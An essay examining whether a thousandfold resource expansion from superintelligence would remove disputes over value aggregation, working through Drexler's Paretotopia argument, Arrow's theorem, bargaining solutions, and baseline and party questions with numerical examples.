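# Would abundance from superintelligence end conflicts over whose values count?

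## What conflict is abundance supposed to end?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. Many of those who expect it also expect abundance, meaning that humanity's total resources would grow by a large factor, with a thousandfold as the standard example. People hold conflicting views about how the world should be, and philosophers and economists have found no way of combining those views that everyone accepts. Some writers hope that abundance could make nearly everyone so much better off that nobody would have to settle whose values count for how much. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the best-known version of this hope and coined the name Paretotopia for the range of futures in which all parties see very large gains.

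### Why anyone would need a rule

A superintelligence powerful enough to reshape the world would affect everyone at once. Suppose it could reorganise farming. Some people want cheap meat, and others want no animals killed for food. Whatever the system did, one of these wishes would prevail, and doing nothing would favour people who like things as they are. The people in charge of it would therefore need value aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences or moral views into one collective choice. A fixed method for doing this is called an aggregation rule. Examples include majority voting, choosing whatever produces the most total satisfaction, and choosing whatever does most for the worst-off person. Value aggregation would still be needed if there were many superintelligent systems, since their owners would have to agree on terms for sharing a world.

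The problem already exists on a small scale. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds it wherever an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person. Chatbot developers, for example, ask people which of two answers is better, fit a scoring function to their choices and train the chatbot to score well. When people disagree, the developers have to combine their votes into a single score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. This eighteenth-century voting rule scores an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. It favours answers that nearly everyone can tolerate over answers that a narrow majority loves and the rest detest. Many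 developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, which produces a different voting rule. An engineer can therefore change how votes count without asking whose values should prevail. Talk of aligning AI with "human values" makes this easy to miss, because people disagree both within and across cultures about which values should govern collective life, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out.

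Every aggregation rule has opponents, partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose three people rank three options. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting has no overall winner. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He wanted a rule that turns any combination of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The rule should also follow the group wherever all its members agree, not simply copy one person, and decide between two options only by how people rank those two. When there are three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions. Theorists still disagree about how much the result matters, since some think it unreasonable to demand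 all of the conditions. One way out is to count how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options, but this requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

### A gain that nobody has to weigh

A small example shows why a larger supply looks like a way around all this. Ana has 8 units of resources and Ben has 2. A utility function is a numerical measure of how much a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose that one unit gives either of them zero points of utility and each doubling adds one point, so Ana has 3 points and Ben has 1. Both have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit adds less utility than the one before. A third unit would add about 0.6 of a point for Ben, while a ninth would add less than 0.2 for Ana.

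| | Ana's units | Ben's units | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| One unit moves from Ana to Ben | 7 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Both holdings double | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Anyone who adds up utilities will favour moving a unit from Ana to Ben, because he gains more than she loses. Ana can object that nobody has shown a point of utility to be worth the same for her as for him. If doubling her share means twice as much to her as doubling his means to him, the choice of rule starts to matter. Maximising the sum of their utilities would give Ana 6.7 of the ten units, while maximising the utility of whichever of them has less would give her only 2.7.

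Doubling both holdings causes no such quarrel. It is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler's coinage borrows from this term. A judge can approve the change without knowing how Ana's points compare with Ben's, because neither of them loses anything. The judge also doesn't need to pick an aggregation rule first. One of Arrow's conditions is that a rule must agree with a unanimous preference, and majority voting and the Borda count both meet it, so people who disagree about the rule can still accept the result.

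Pareto improvements eventually run out. With only ten units to divide, every division that uses all ten is on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no further Pareto improvement is possible. That includes a split of 9 and 1 as well as a split of 5 and 5. Once Ana and Ben reach the frontier, one can gain only at the other's expense, and the old dispute about how much weight each should get returns. Growth to twenty units moves the frontier outward, so both can gain again. But they still need a bargaining rule to choose among the many divisions of twenty that both prefer to the start, and growth doesn't supply one.

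Whether both parties gain also depends on the baseline, the starting position against which they measure gains and losses. A move from 8 units for Ana and 2 for Ben to 16 and 4 benefits both. If they had each started with 5, the same outcome would have left Ben one unit worse off, and he would have had reason to refuse it.

### Scarcity and disagreement

The idea that abundance would end conflict is much older than computers. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a world in which nature supplies everyone with whatever they could want, without labour or uncertainty. He argued that nobody there would have thought of justice, because there is no point in dividing goods when everyone has more than enough, or in calling an object mine when I can reach out and take another. As evidence, he noted that people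 leave air and water in common wherever they are plentiful. He added that countries quarrel over rights at sea only because the profits of navigation are limited. He also observed that an unequal division takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich, an early statement of diminishing marginal utility.

Hume's argument is narrower than it looks. By justice he meant mainly the rules of property and the keeping of promises, and he assumed that abundance would satisfy even the most voracious appetite. He also noted that the poets who imagined a golden age with rivers of wine and milk had removed avarice, ambition and cruelty from the human heart, so the peace they described did not depend on abundance alone.

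Two centuries later, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) built on Hume's account in *A Theory of Justice*. He used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that give rise to questions of justice. Some of these conditions are external, above all moderate scarcity, in which cooperation benefits people but produces less than they demand. Others concern people themselves, who have different plans of life and differ in religion, philosophy and political belief. People don't have to be selfish for these conditions to hold. Rawls wrote that the ideals of saints and heroes can be "as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests", and he thought conflicts over such ideals were the most tragic of all.

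Abundance bears on scarcity but may leave differences of doctrine in place. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, quotes a later essay in which Rawls allowed that humanity might overcome scarcity but assumed that deep differences of doctrine would remain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further, arguing that people in a land of plenty would still need rules of justice because they would want different things done with what they had. Tebble adds a case that no quantity of goods can resolve, in which one creed requires a certain place of worship but allows others to build theirs, a second requires that its own temple be the only one, and a third forbids temples altogether.

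Tebble concludes that scarcity does not help explain why societies need justice. That seems right if the question is whether a rich society would need rules at all. But it leaves largely open how much human conflict comes from shortage, so a believer in abundance could accept Tebble's point and still expect most quarrels to fade.

The cases show two kinds of conflict. In a conflict over resources, each party wants more of something whose supply can grow, and enough of it can satisfy both. In a conflict over what the world should be like, the parties want incompatible outcomes. Suppose Ben wants a temple on the island's only hill and Ana thinks building there is a sin. Building the temple and leaving the hill without one are both on the Pareto frontier, whether Ben and Ana own ten units or ten thousand, unless one of them would give way in exchange for something else.

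Greater wealth cannot show who is right, and greater intelligence might not either. Hume thought that a rule giving the largest possessions to the most virtuous might work under an infinitely intelligent ruler, but that among human beings it would destroy society, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. A superintelligence might see merit better than people do, but it would still need a standard of merit, and we can't count on people to agree on one, however long they reflect. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that even a shared ethical theory leaves many details open. It adds that if there are no moral facts independent of what people think, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same conclusions.

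### Where the abundance would come from

Predictions of abundance were easy to find in 2026. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, after a White House summit on AI in September, forecast a universal high income and better healthcare. Musk had also predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed and expected money still to matter in ten years' time, according to *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (IBTimes UK, 2026). But in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and wrote that with these, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. The investor Vinod Khosla attached a similar condition to Musk's prediction, saying that money will cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg,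 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Both conditions are a problem for the hope that abundance would end political conflict, because abundance cannot make a political settlement easy if it depends on that settlement.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the mechanism in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first of its two stages, AI takes over research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster, so the combined effort rises sharply once AI matches human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort. They allow that it might take a 10,000-fold rise, because laboratory equipment and slow experiments would hold progress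 back. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold.

The second stage depends on robots. Until now, machines have needed people to work alongside them, so the supply of people has limited output. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, factories could make the robots that build the next factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months. Based on how living things copy themselves, they suggest that growth could peak at doublings in weeks or days. There would be enough energy for many doublings. Humanity produces energy equal to roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and collectors on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could raise the total a hundredfold. A thousandfold increase would take about a tenth of that sunlight, or collectors in space.

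Researchers disagree widely about how fast AI would advance technology and the economy. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several estimates. Ajeya Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of AI taking over its own development. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. A more common argument is that the world economy would grow by over 30 percent a year. Epoch AI considers very rapid improvement in AI itself quite plausible, but it regards comparisons with fast-breeding organisms as weak evidence. It also complains that almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular technology would be to build, and Binder's work is the only public example it can think of that does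 so with explicit assumptions about AI.

The spread matters because it determines how long people would have to agree on how to share the gains. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings. At 3 percent a year, close to the recent growth of the world economy, that would take some 230 years, so nobody now alive would see it. At 30 percent it would take 26 years, and with a doubling every month it would take about ten months.

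## How does Drexler argue that a thousandfold expansion would align rivals?

Drexler argues that rivals who expect a thousandfold expansion have much less reason to fight over shares than rivals dividing a fixed stock, because each can get most of what it wants from a division the others would accept. He uses "goal alignment" to mean bringing the aims of rival people, companies and states closer together, rather than making an AI system do what its makers intend. He presented the argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London (Drexler, 2018), and returned to it in an August 2024 article of the same title in his newsletter, *AI Prospects* (Drexler, 2024). *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later survey of the newsletter's first two years, summarizes the argument in a paragraph.

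### From a fixed stock to a thousandfold expansion

The 2024 article begins with two parties, A and B, dividing a fixed quantity of resources. Whatever A gains, B loses, so their interests are directly opposed. Drexler then measures utility instead of resources. He assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same amount, as it was for Ana and Ben. The parties' interests are still opposed, but fighting looks more wasteful because B may lose far more utility than A gains.

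Drexler makes his case with diagrams, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose A and B start with 0.5 units each and measure their gains with the natural logarithm (ln), so that a doubling counts as a gain of 0.69. If A increases its share from 50 to 90 percent while the total stays fixed, A gains ln 1.8, or 0.59. B drops from 0.5 units to 0.1 and loses 1.61.

Drexler calls a 50 percent increase in the total a moderate expansion, though it would take about twelve years at 3.5 percent a year, his figure for the usual growth of the world economy. An equal split of the larger total would give each party 0.75 units, a gain of ln 1.5 = 0.41. But A would gain much more, ln 2.7 = 0.99, by taking 90 percent. It would then hold 1.35 units and B would hold 0.15, less than a third of what B started with.

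If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each party 500 units and a gain of 6.91. If A takes 90 percent instead, it gets 900 units and a gain of 7.50, while B still gets 100 units, 200 times its starting amount.

| Total resources | A's gain from an equal split | A's gain from taking 90% | B's holding after A takes 90%, as a multiple of its start | A grab pays if the chance of failure is below |
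|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 200 | 7.8% |

In the talk, Drexler points out that which of two kinds of greed is worse for the other party depends on how much the total grows. When resources grow by half, a party that takes all the gains leaves the other party, B, with what it had at the start, while a party that takes 90 percent of the total leaves B much poorer. After a thousandfold expansion, taking all the gains still leaves B with 0.5 units, but taking 90 percent of the total leaves it with 100. With these starting amounts, the two leave B equally well off at a fivefold expansion, when a tenth of the total equals what B had at the start. Beyond that point, even a very lopsided division can be a Pareto improvement.

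Drexler's Paretotopia doesn't require equality. In his example, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the world's poor remain the poorest but have orbital spacecraft. He told the audience that he meant this seriously, given good enough means of production. Poverty would end in this scenario without anyone having to decide whether the rich deserve their lead.

### Why a grab would not pay

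After a thousandfold expansion, A still prefers 900 units to 500. Drexler expects A to settle for something nearer 500 because "greed brings risk". A party can expect support if it proposes something reasonably fair, but trying to take nearly everything gives the others reason to oppose it. The 2024 article adds that a conflict could lead to global destruction.

The more resources grow, the less risk it takes to deter A from a grab. Suppose that A can have an equal split for certain, and that a failed grab returns it to its starting 0.5 units, so that it forgoes all the growth but loses nothing else. If p is the chance of failure, a grab under a thousandfold expansion is worth (1 − p) × 7.50 on average, against 6.91 for the equal split, so A does better by grabbing only when p is below 7.8 percent. When resources grow by half, the values are (1 − p) × 0.99 and 0.41, and A does better by grabbing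 whenever p is below 59 percent. With fixed resources, A has no growth to forgo, so any chance of success makes a grab worthwhile.

On a logarithmic scale, expansion doesn't change the value of the extra share. The gap between half and 90 percent is ln 1.8 = 0.59 in all three cases, because the total appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. But expansion does increase the gain that A would lose by failing, from zero to 0.41 and then to 6.91.

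*Framework for a Hypercapable World* blurs this point by stating in a footnote that, under logarithmic utility and with a single large move, the marginal utility of capturing a greater share of the gains diminishes. It diminishes as a fraction of the whole gain, but its absolute amount does not fall, and even rises if each party's original holding is safe and only the growth is divided. In that case, going from half of the gains to 90 percent of them adds 0.24 to A's utility when resources grow by half, and 0.59 when they grow a thousandfold. The survey is probably not the best text for judging Drexler, since he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, select and summarise the core of his articles and then edited the result. Several readers who commented on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic guide to his work, found the survey vague and its claims insufficiently supported.

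The 7.8 percent figure depends on assumptions that Drexler leaves open, including how bad failure would be. Suppose a failed grab starts a war that leaves A with a thousandth of what it had. A grab would then be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 7.4 percent, even if resources had grown by only 50 percent. A terrible war thus deters A about as well as a thousandfold expansion does when failure is harmless. If failure means losing everything, the loss is infinite on a logarithmic scale, so no prize would justify the risk at any level of wealth. Abundance therefore adds most to deterrence where a failed grab would otherwise do A little harm.

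In a world of many states and companies, the incentive to grab is a good deal stronger than the two-party diagram suggests. With only two parties, A's fair share is already half, so taking everything would at most double it. Suppose ten equal parties divide a thousandfold expansion, and one of them tries to take 90 percent of the total. Success would give it nine times its fair share, an extra gain of ln 9 = 2.20, and the attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of failure below 24 percent. If it succeeded, the other nine would still each have about 111 times what they started with.

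Abundance also gives B less reason to put up the resistance that is supposed to make greed risky. If B gives in to a grab after a thousandfold expansion, it still gains 5.30. If successful resistance would restore the equal split and failed resistance would return B to its start, B should resist only if its chance of success is at least 77 percent. When resources grow by only half, B would lose 1.20 by giving in, so it has good reason to resist. Abundance therefore gives both sides more to lose, A from a failed grab and B from opposing one. B might still resist out of anger at unfair treatment, but a model that counts only resources leaves out that motive.

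### A party that expects to win

In this calculation, a party that is certain to succeed chooses the grab. It faces no risk, and it gains 7.50 from the grab compared with 6.91 from sharing.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler gives two great powers 95 points each if both seek a stable defence. A power that wins dominance gets 100, and one that loses gets minus 100. Under these payoffs, too, a bid for dominance can beat cooperation, but only if its chance of failure is below 2.5 percent. This threshold is stricter than the logarithmic one because Drexler counts defeat as a catastrophe. If both powers seek dominance, he marks the result as plus or minus 100 with a question mark, which averages zero at even odds.

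Suppose, though, that a power seeking dominance always beats a rival that seeks only cooperation. Each power then does better by seeking dominance, whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if its rival cooperates, and an average of zero instead of minus 100 if its rival doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a gain of five points is enough to create it. Drexler writes that informed powers with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate, and he looks to new defensive systems to make that choice safe. Without such systems, powers might still seek dominance even though they would gain little from it.

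His main reply is that no power can be sure of winning. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) gives several reasons. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power than anyone had planned for. Rivals work in secret and steal from each other, and technologies have often performed unpredictably in war. Drexler's example of hidden knowledge is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. He also expects this uncertainty to last, because nobody can know now whether it will end later.

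That describes a close race reasonably well, but Drexler accepts that the race may not stay close. Explosive advances could give one side an enormous military lead, and it might become clear who was ahead. He warns that a side that expected to lose might then take extreme measures, such as a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy data centres without directly killing anyone. Growing confidence on one side could therefore bring on the conflict. This strengthens the case for an early agreement, but it also implies that the uncertainty that makes greed unwise might not last.

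Deterrence also depends on the odds as a government sees them, which may differ from the true odds. A government that put its chance of winning at 95 percent would make the grab under the logarithmic figures but hold back under the figures in *Coercive Cooperation*. Neither result is robust when a few percentage points that nobody can measure could change the decision.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also start from diminishing marginal utility, but their argument depends less on fear of retaliation. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or when or where, so people who would gain much more from a first fortune than from a second have reason to agree in advance to share the winnings, much as they buy insurance. Once the winner is known, the argument relies on modest generosity. They calculate that if the world economy grew between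 50 and 75 times larger, 5 percent of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state could transform other people's lives with 0.1 percent of its income, and the important thing would be that it gave something.

If A were certain to win and took 99 percent of the thousandfold total instead of all of it, A would give up only 0.01 of utility, and B would have 10 units, twenty times its starting amount. This reasoning fills a gap in Drexler's argument because it applies to a winner with nobody to fear. But it requires the winner to care at least slightly about the loser, whereas Drexler meant his argument to work on rivals who care only about themselves.

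### One large step, seen from today

Drexler has another reply to the point that the gap stays at 0.59. In a footnote to the 2024 article, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption and faces two choices. The first is between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000, and the second is between rising to $100 million and rising to $200 million. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the options is the same in both choices. But he says most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the person's position when judging it, and that his argument concerns a single decision, made from today's position, about a very large expansion.

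This is plausible up to a point. If A and B each live on $100,000 today, a thousandfold expansion would give A $100 million from an equal split or $180 million from a successful grab. Few people on an ordinary income would take much risk for the extra $80 million, and many would have little use for it. If A sees it that way, A has less to gain from greed. A party certain of winning would still prefer the larger sum, but only weakly, so a small drawback or a mild scruple might stop it.

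However, the reply works by replacing the logarithm with an observation about how people feel about their own consumption. Governments and companies also want resources for other purposes. A general deciding how many drones are enough looks at how many the enemy has, and takes little comfort in the army once having had far fewer. Some people also have linear values, for which twice the resources are always twice as good, and they would accept much worse odds than the logarithm allows.

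The parties also probably wouldn't face the expansion as a single step, since they could reconsider at each of the ten or so doublings. In one doubling, an equal split gives A a gain of 0.69 and taking 90 percent gives it 1.28, so a grab that risks only that step's growth is worthwhile when the chance of failure is below 46 percent. That threshold is much closer to the one for resources growing by half than to the one for thousandfold growth. A failed grab might also shut A out of all later growth, which would restore most of the deterrent. But once A is living on $100 million a year, reaching $200 million only doubles its income, and the quarrel over shares may seem as important as it did at $100,000.

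Drexler sees the difficulty and warns in the same footnote that a series of small decisions is not the same as one transforming decision. The parties would therefore need to strike a bargain before the expansion and be unable to reopen it afterwards. Monthly doublings would fit the whole expansion into one planning horizon but leave little time to negotiate. Slower growth would give the parties time to talk, but also many occasions to change their minds.

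Rivals must also expect the thousandfold gain for it to influence their choices beforehand, so Drexler spent much of the 2018 talk on persuasion. He complained that there is no overlap between the technologies policy-makers find credible and those that physics and engineering show to be realistic. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats first discuss milder versions, such as very cheap solar energy, and draft agreements that governments could take up when events gave them what he called a "hard shove". Fighting over resources in the South China Sea, his example of current policy, would then look absurd. *how and why to read drexler on ai* compares this approach to judo because it tries to arrange things so that powerful people pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. The guide also notes that he says little about several important questions.

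### What Drexler concedes

In the 2024 article, Drexler calls competition for resources only one cause of conflict and says a resource-based framework captures one facet of a complex reality. He lists several factors that weaken his case and some that help it, including desires that people can fully satisfy and information goods that one person can use without leaving less for others.

One problem is the wish for status. Drexler thinks large differences in wealth could continue while everyone enjoyed a high standard of living, and that this would ease the problem "to some degree". The spacecraft example leaves everyone's rank unchanged, which should suit people at the top better than people who hope to rise.

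Drexler is less hopeful about people who want power over others, a value he calls problematic. No increase in total resources can give two rivals command over each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that typical people get quickly diminishing marginal utility from power. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. That is probably true of most people, but those who compete to run states and companies may be exceptions.

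The argument also depends on security. Drexler said in the talk that people object to others having vast resources largely because the owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense. If A's 900 units buy an army that can seize B's 100, B's gain is worth little. Drexler believes advanced defensive systems could protect unequal parties from one another, but *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states explicitly that abundance changes only what the parties want and that the security problem has to be solved separately.

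Finally, conflicts can outlive their causes. Drexler traces war back to tribal competition for land, but he accepts that religion, ethnicity and old grievances now also drive conflict, and that the effects of competition for resources would persist indefinitely even if the competition ended. *Coercive Cooperation* acknowledges in a footnote that his 95 and 100 points, which measure material welfare, may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or of taking back sacred national soil. If a government valued that joy at 20 points, a certain victory would be worth 120 points against 95, and the government would accept about an 11 percent chance of failure, up from 2.5 percent.

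### Incentives and rules

Drexler claims that rivals who expected a large enough expansion, and could not be sure of seizing it, would do better to seek terms that the others could accept. With the qualifications already given, the arithmetic supports this. But it does not show that abundance would make an aggregation rule unnecessary, because the choice of terms remains as open as it was for Ana and Ben. Drexler said only that what matters is "some reasonable division of gains", and that each party should aim for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the rest.

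The 2024 article suggests that abundance would reduce concern about competing notions of fairness. Suppose A and B are arguing over how to divide resources, with A's share anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. The difference between those extremes is worth ln 9 = 2.20 to A, whether resources have grown by half or a thousandfold. If they have grown by half, A's outcome ranges from a loss of 1.20 to a gain of 0.99, so A must win a good part of the argument to avoid ending up poorer. After a thousandfold expansion, A gains between 5.30 and 7.50. The two still have as much to argue about, but whoever loses would still be far richer than before, which ought to make the argument less dangerous.

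The stronger claim requires assuming that people care only about things that can be divided into shares, and that what one person does with a share doesn't affect anyone else's. Drexler did not claim this. He wanted many coexisting policies, with no single pattern for the whole world, and said they would have to be acceptable to groups including the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. He described working out what would satisfy such different groups as hard intellectual work that still needed doing.

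Bostrom and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim with the example of a social planner who must weigh animal welfare against people's wish for cheap meat. A planner who cares only slightly about animals would allow factory farming in a poor society and discourage it in a sufficiently rich one. In an extravagantly rich society, it might hardly matter how much the planner cared about animals, as long as the planner cared at all. But somebody would still have to decide that animals count. Drexler's definition of a Paretotopian outcome calls for a similar decision. It requires only that almost everyone be better off and almost no one worse off, so somebody has to judge which losses are small enough to accept.

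## If nearly everyone can gain, must anyone still choose a rule?

As resources grow, a larger share of the possible divisions makes everyone better off, so requiring that everyone gain does less to narrow the choice. Suppose A and B again start with 0.5 units each. If the total grows to 1.5 units, neither ends up worse off as long as A gets between 0.5 and 1 unit, which covers a third of the possible divisions. If the total grows to 1,000 units, A can get anything from 0.5 to 999.5, which covers 99.9 percent of them. Requiring that nobody be harmed then excludes only the divisions that leave one party with less than 0.5 units. Giving A 999 units and B 1 unit would be a Pareto improvement, and so would the reverse.

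Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways in which superintelligence could change who holds wealth. Wealth could become concentrated, or it could be reshuffled so thoroughly that a person's wealth today would not predict their wealth afterwards. They claim only that extreme versions of these outcomes are more likely than in ordinary times, not that either is likely. With enough growth, both could leave everybody richer, but people would still have strong views about them.

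### Four rules for one division

The parties need a rule to choose among so many acceptable divisions. Two common rules, which appeared earlier with Ana and Ben, are to maximise the sum of utilities and to do as much as possible for whoever has least. Two others come from bargaining theory and start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain.

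Suppose A and B have 1,000 units to divide, and A gets three times as much utility from each unit as B does. If they fail to agree, each keeps the 0.5 units it started with. Maximising total utility gives A everything except B's 0.5 units, and A would get those too without a guarantee that nobody loses. Doing the most for the worse-off party means equalising their utilities, which gives A 250 units and B 750. Nash bargaining maximises the product of their gains in utility, which gives them 500 units each. Tripling A's utility triples that product for every possible division, so it doesn't change which division is best.

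The results change if utility is logarithmic, with each doubling still worth three times as much to A as to B.

| Rule | A's units if every unit adds equal utility | A's units if every doubling adds equal utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 999.5 | 750 |
| Do the most for the worse-off party | 250 | 6.3 |
| Nash bargaining | 500 | 500 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 500 | 500 |
| Nash bargaining, if A could secure 600 alone | 800 | 922 |

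With diminishing marginal utility, the split of resources that maximises total utility becomes fairly moderate, while the split that equalises utility becomes very unequal. A gains so much utility from each doubling of its resources that it needs only 6.3 units to be as well off as B, which gets the other 993.7.

The two bargaining rules give the same result here because A and B could each gain up to the same number of units. The results differ if, say, B has no use for more than 100 units and every unit up to that limit adds equal utility. Nash bargaining then gives B all 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B 91 and A 909, so each gets about 91 percent of their maximum possible gain.

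Under Nash bargaining, new options can even make someone worse off. Suppose A and B can choose an arrangement worth 75 points to each, or one worth 100 points to either of them and nothing to the other. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. They choose 75 each. A new technology then adds an arrangement worth 100 points to A and 70 to B. Multiplying their points gives 7,000, against 5,625 for the old choice, so the rule now selects the new arrangement. B loses five points even though all the old options are still there. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would instead draw lots between the new arrangement and B's favourite, with odds that gave each of them about 77 points on average. New options cannot cause such a loss under Nash bargaining when the parties are only dividing more of a single resource, but superintelligence would bring new kinds of goods as well as larger quantities.

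According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), no solution to the bargaining problem has every property that people might reasonably want, and none is clearly best. Nash's solution has four of these properties, including that the outcome doesn't depend on how each party's utility is scaled, but it can leave a party worse off when the available options improve. A rule that gives the parties gains in a fixed proportion avoids this problem, and its outcome stays stable if some of the parties later bargain again among themselves. But it requires a common scale for different people's utilities.

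Such a scale is hard to find, and having more resources doesn't help. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on how humans might live alongside conscious AI systems, points out that multiplying a person's utilities by a constant changes none of that person's choices. A's choices therefore can't show that a unit is worth three times as much to A as to B. One remedy is to rescale utilities so that everyone has equal influence, but then a machine as simple as a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person.

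### What the parties bring to the table

The last row of the table shows how much prior power matters. Suppose A could secure 600 units without B's agreement, leaving B with its original 0.5. Agreement now adds only about 400 units to what the two would have without it. When every unit adds equal utility, Nash bargaining splits that surplus evenly, so A gets about 800 and B about 200. With logarithmic utility, B gets only 78, because it is so keen to avoid being left with half a unit that it will accept a smaller share.

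A rule that ignores what each party could get alone would not have this effect. Equalising utility, for example, would still give A 250 units in the first case. A would have no reason to accept 250 when it could take 600, so someone would have to be strong enough to impose the rule on A.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite met the same difficulty in a 1954 lecture that first brought formal game theory into ethics. In his example, two men, Luke and Matthew, compete for a limited resource. Open conflict is the worst possible outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Three leading bargaining solutions all give Matthew the larger share, though they differ in how much larger. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that weighting people's interests by their bargaining power comes "perilously close to" the doctrine that might makes right. Such weighting also gives no guidance to anyone who wants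 to help the vulnerable regardless of what they could bargain for.

People who plan to bargain over how to divide the gains after superintelligence arrives are leaving much of that decision to whoever controls the computers and weapons by then. Their plan also gives every party a reason to improve beforehand what it would get if bargaining failed, or to reduce what someone else would get.

Leaving everything to markets doesn't avoid the choice either. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics shows that trade reaches the Pareto frontier if competition is perfect and there are no harmful side effects on third parties. But the frontier includes outcomes where one person is extremely rich and billions are miserable. The second theorem shows that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, markets can reach any point on the frontier if somebody first redistributes what people own. The redistribution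 may have to be very large, and the theorem doesn't specify which one to choose.

Ownership would probably matter more after superintelligence than it does now. If machines replaced most human labour, as Bostrom and colleagues expect, a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital, and capital income has always been less evenly distributed than wages. People with no assets beyond their ability to work might end up poorer than they are today, even if the economy wasted nothing.

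### Better off than when?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler compares the future with the current state of the world. This baseline is natural and easy to improve on, but several others are at least as defensible.

People could instead compare their position with what they would have had without superintelligence. An economy growing 3.5 percent a year without it would be 2.8 times as large after thirty years. Someone whose income would have kept pace with that growth, but only doubled with superintelligence, would have gained by Drexler's baseline, which counts from today, and lost by this one. People whose land was taken a generation ago have a different complaint, because counting from today treats the present owner as entitled to keep it.

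Even if a plan leaves nobody worse off in the end, billions of people could be owed compensation for the risk it imposed on them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die with everyone else if superintelligence destroyed humanity. If the gamble succeeds and she receives nothing, she is no worse off than before. The plan is still objectionable when judged by her prospects rather than the outcome, because other people exposed her to danger for their own benefit. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that everyone who bears the risk should get some share of the gains.

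A Nash bargain struck before the expansion could also differ greatly from one struck afterwards, even with the same parties and the same rule. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers people who badly want a comfortable life and have a weaker but unlimited desire for more of everything else. Today they might give up most of the future in exchange for comfort. Once rich, they would already have that comfort, so bargaining over the rest would be much harder.

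### Who counts as a party?

So far, A and B have been the only parties. In practice, people would have to decide whose gains and losses matter, and they were already arguing about one part of this in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, and it also uses the document in training. In it, the company says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and calls for caution.

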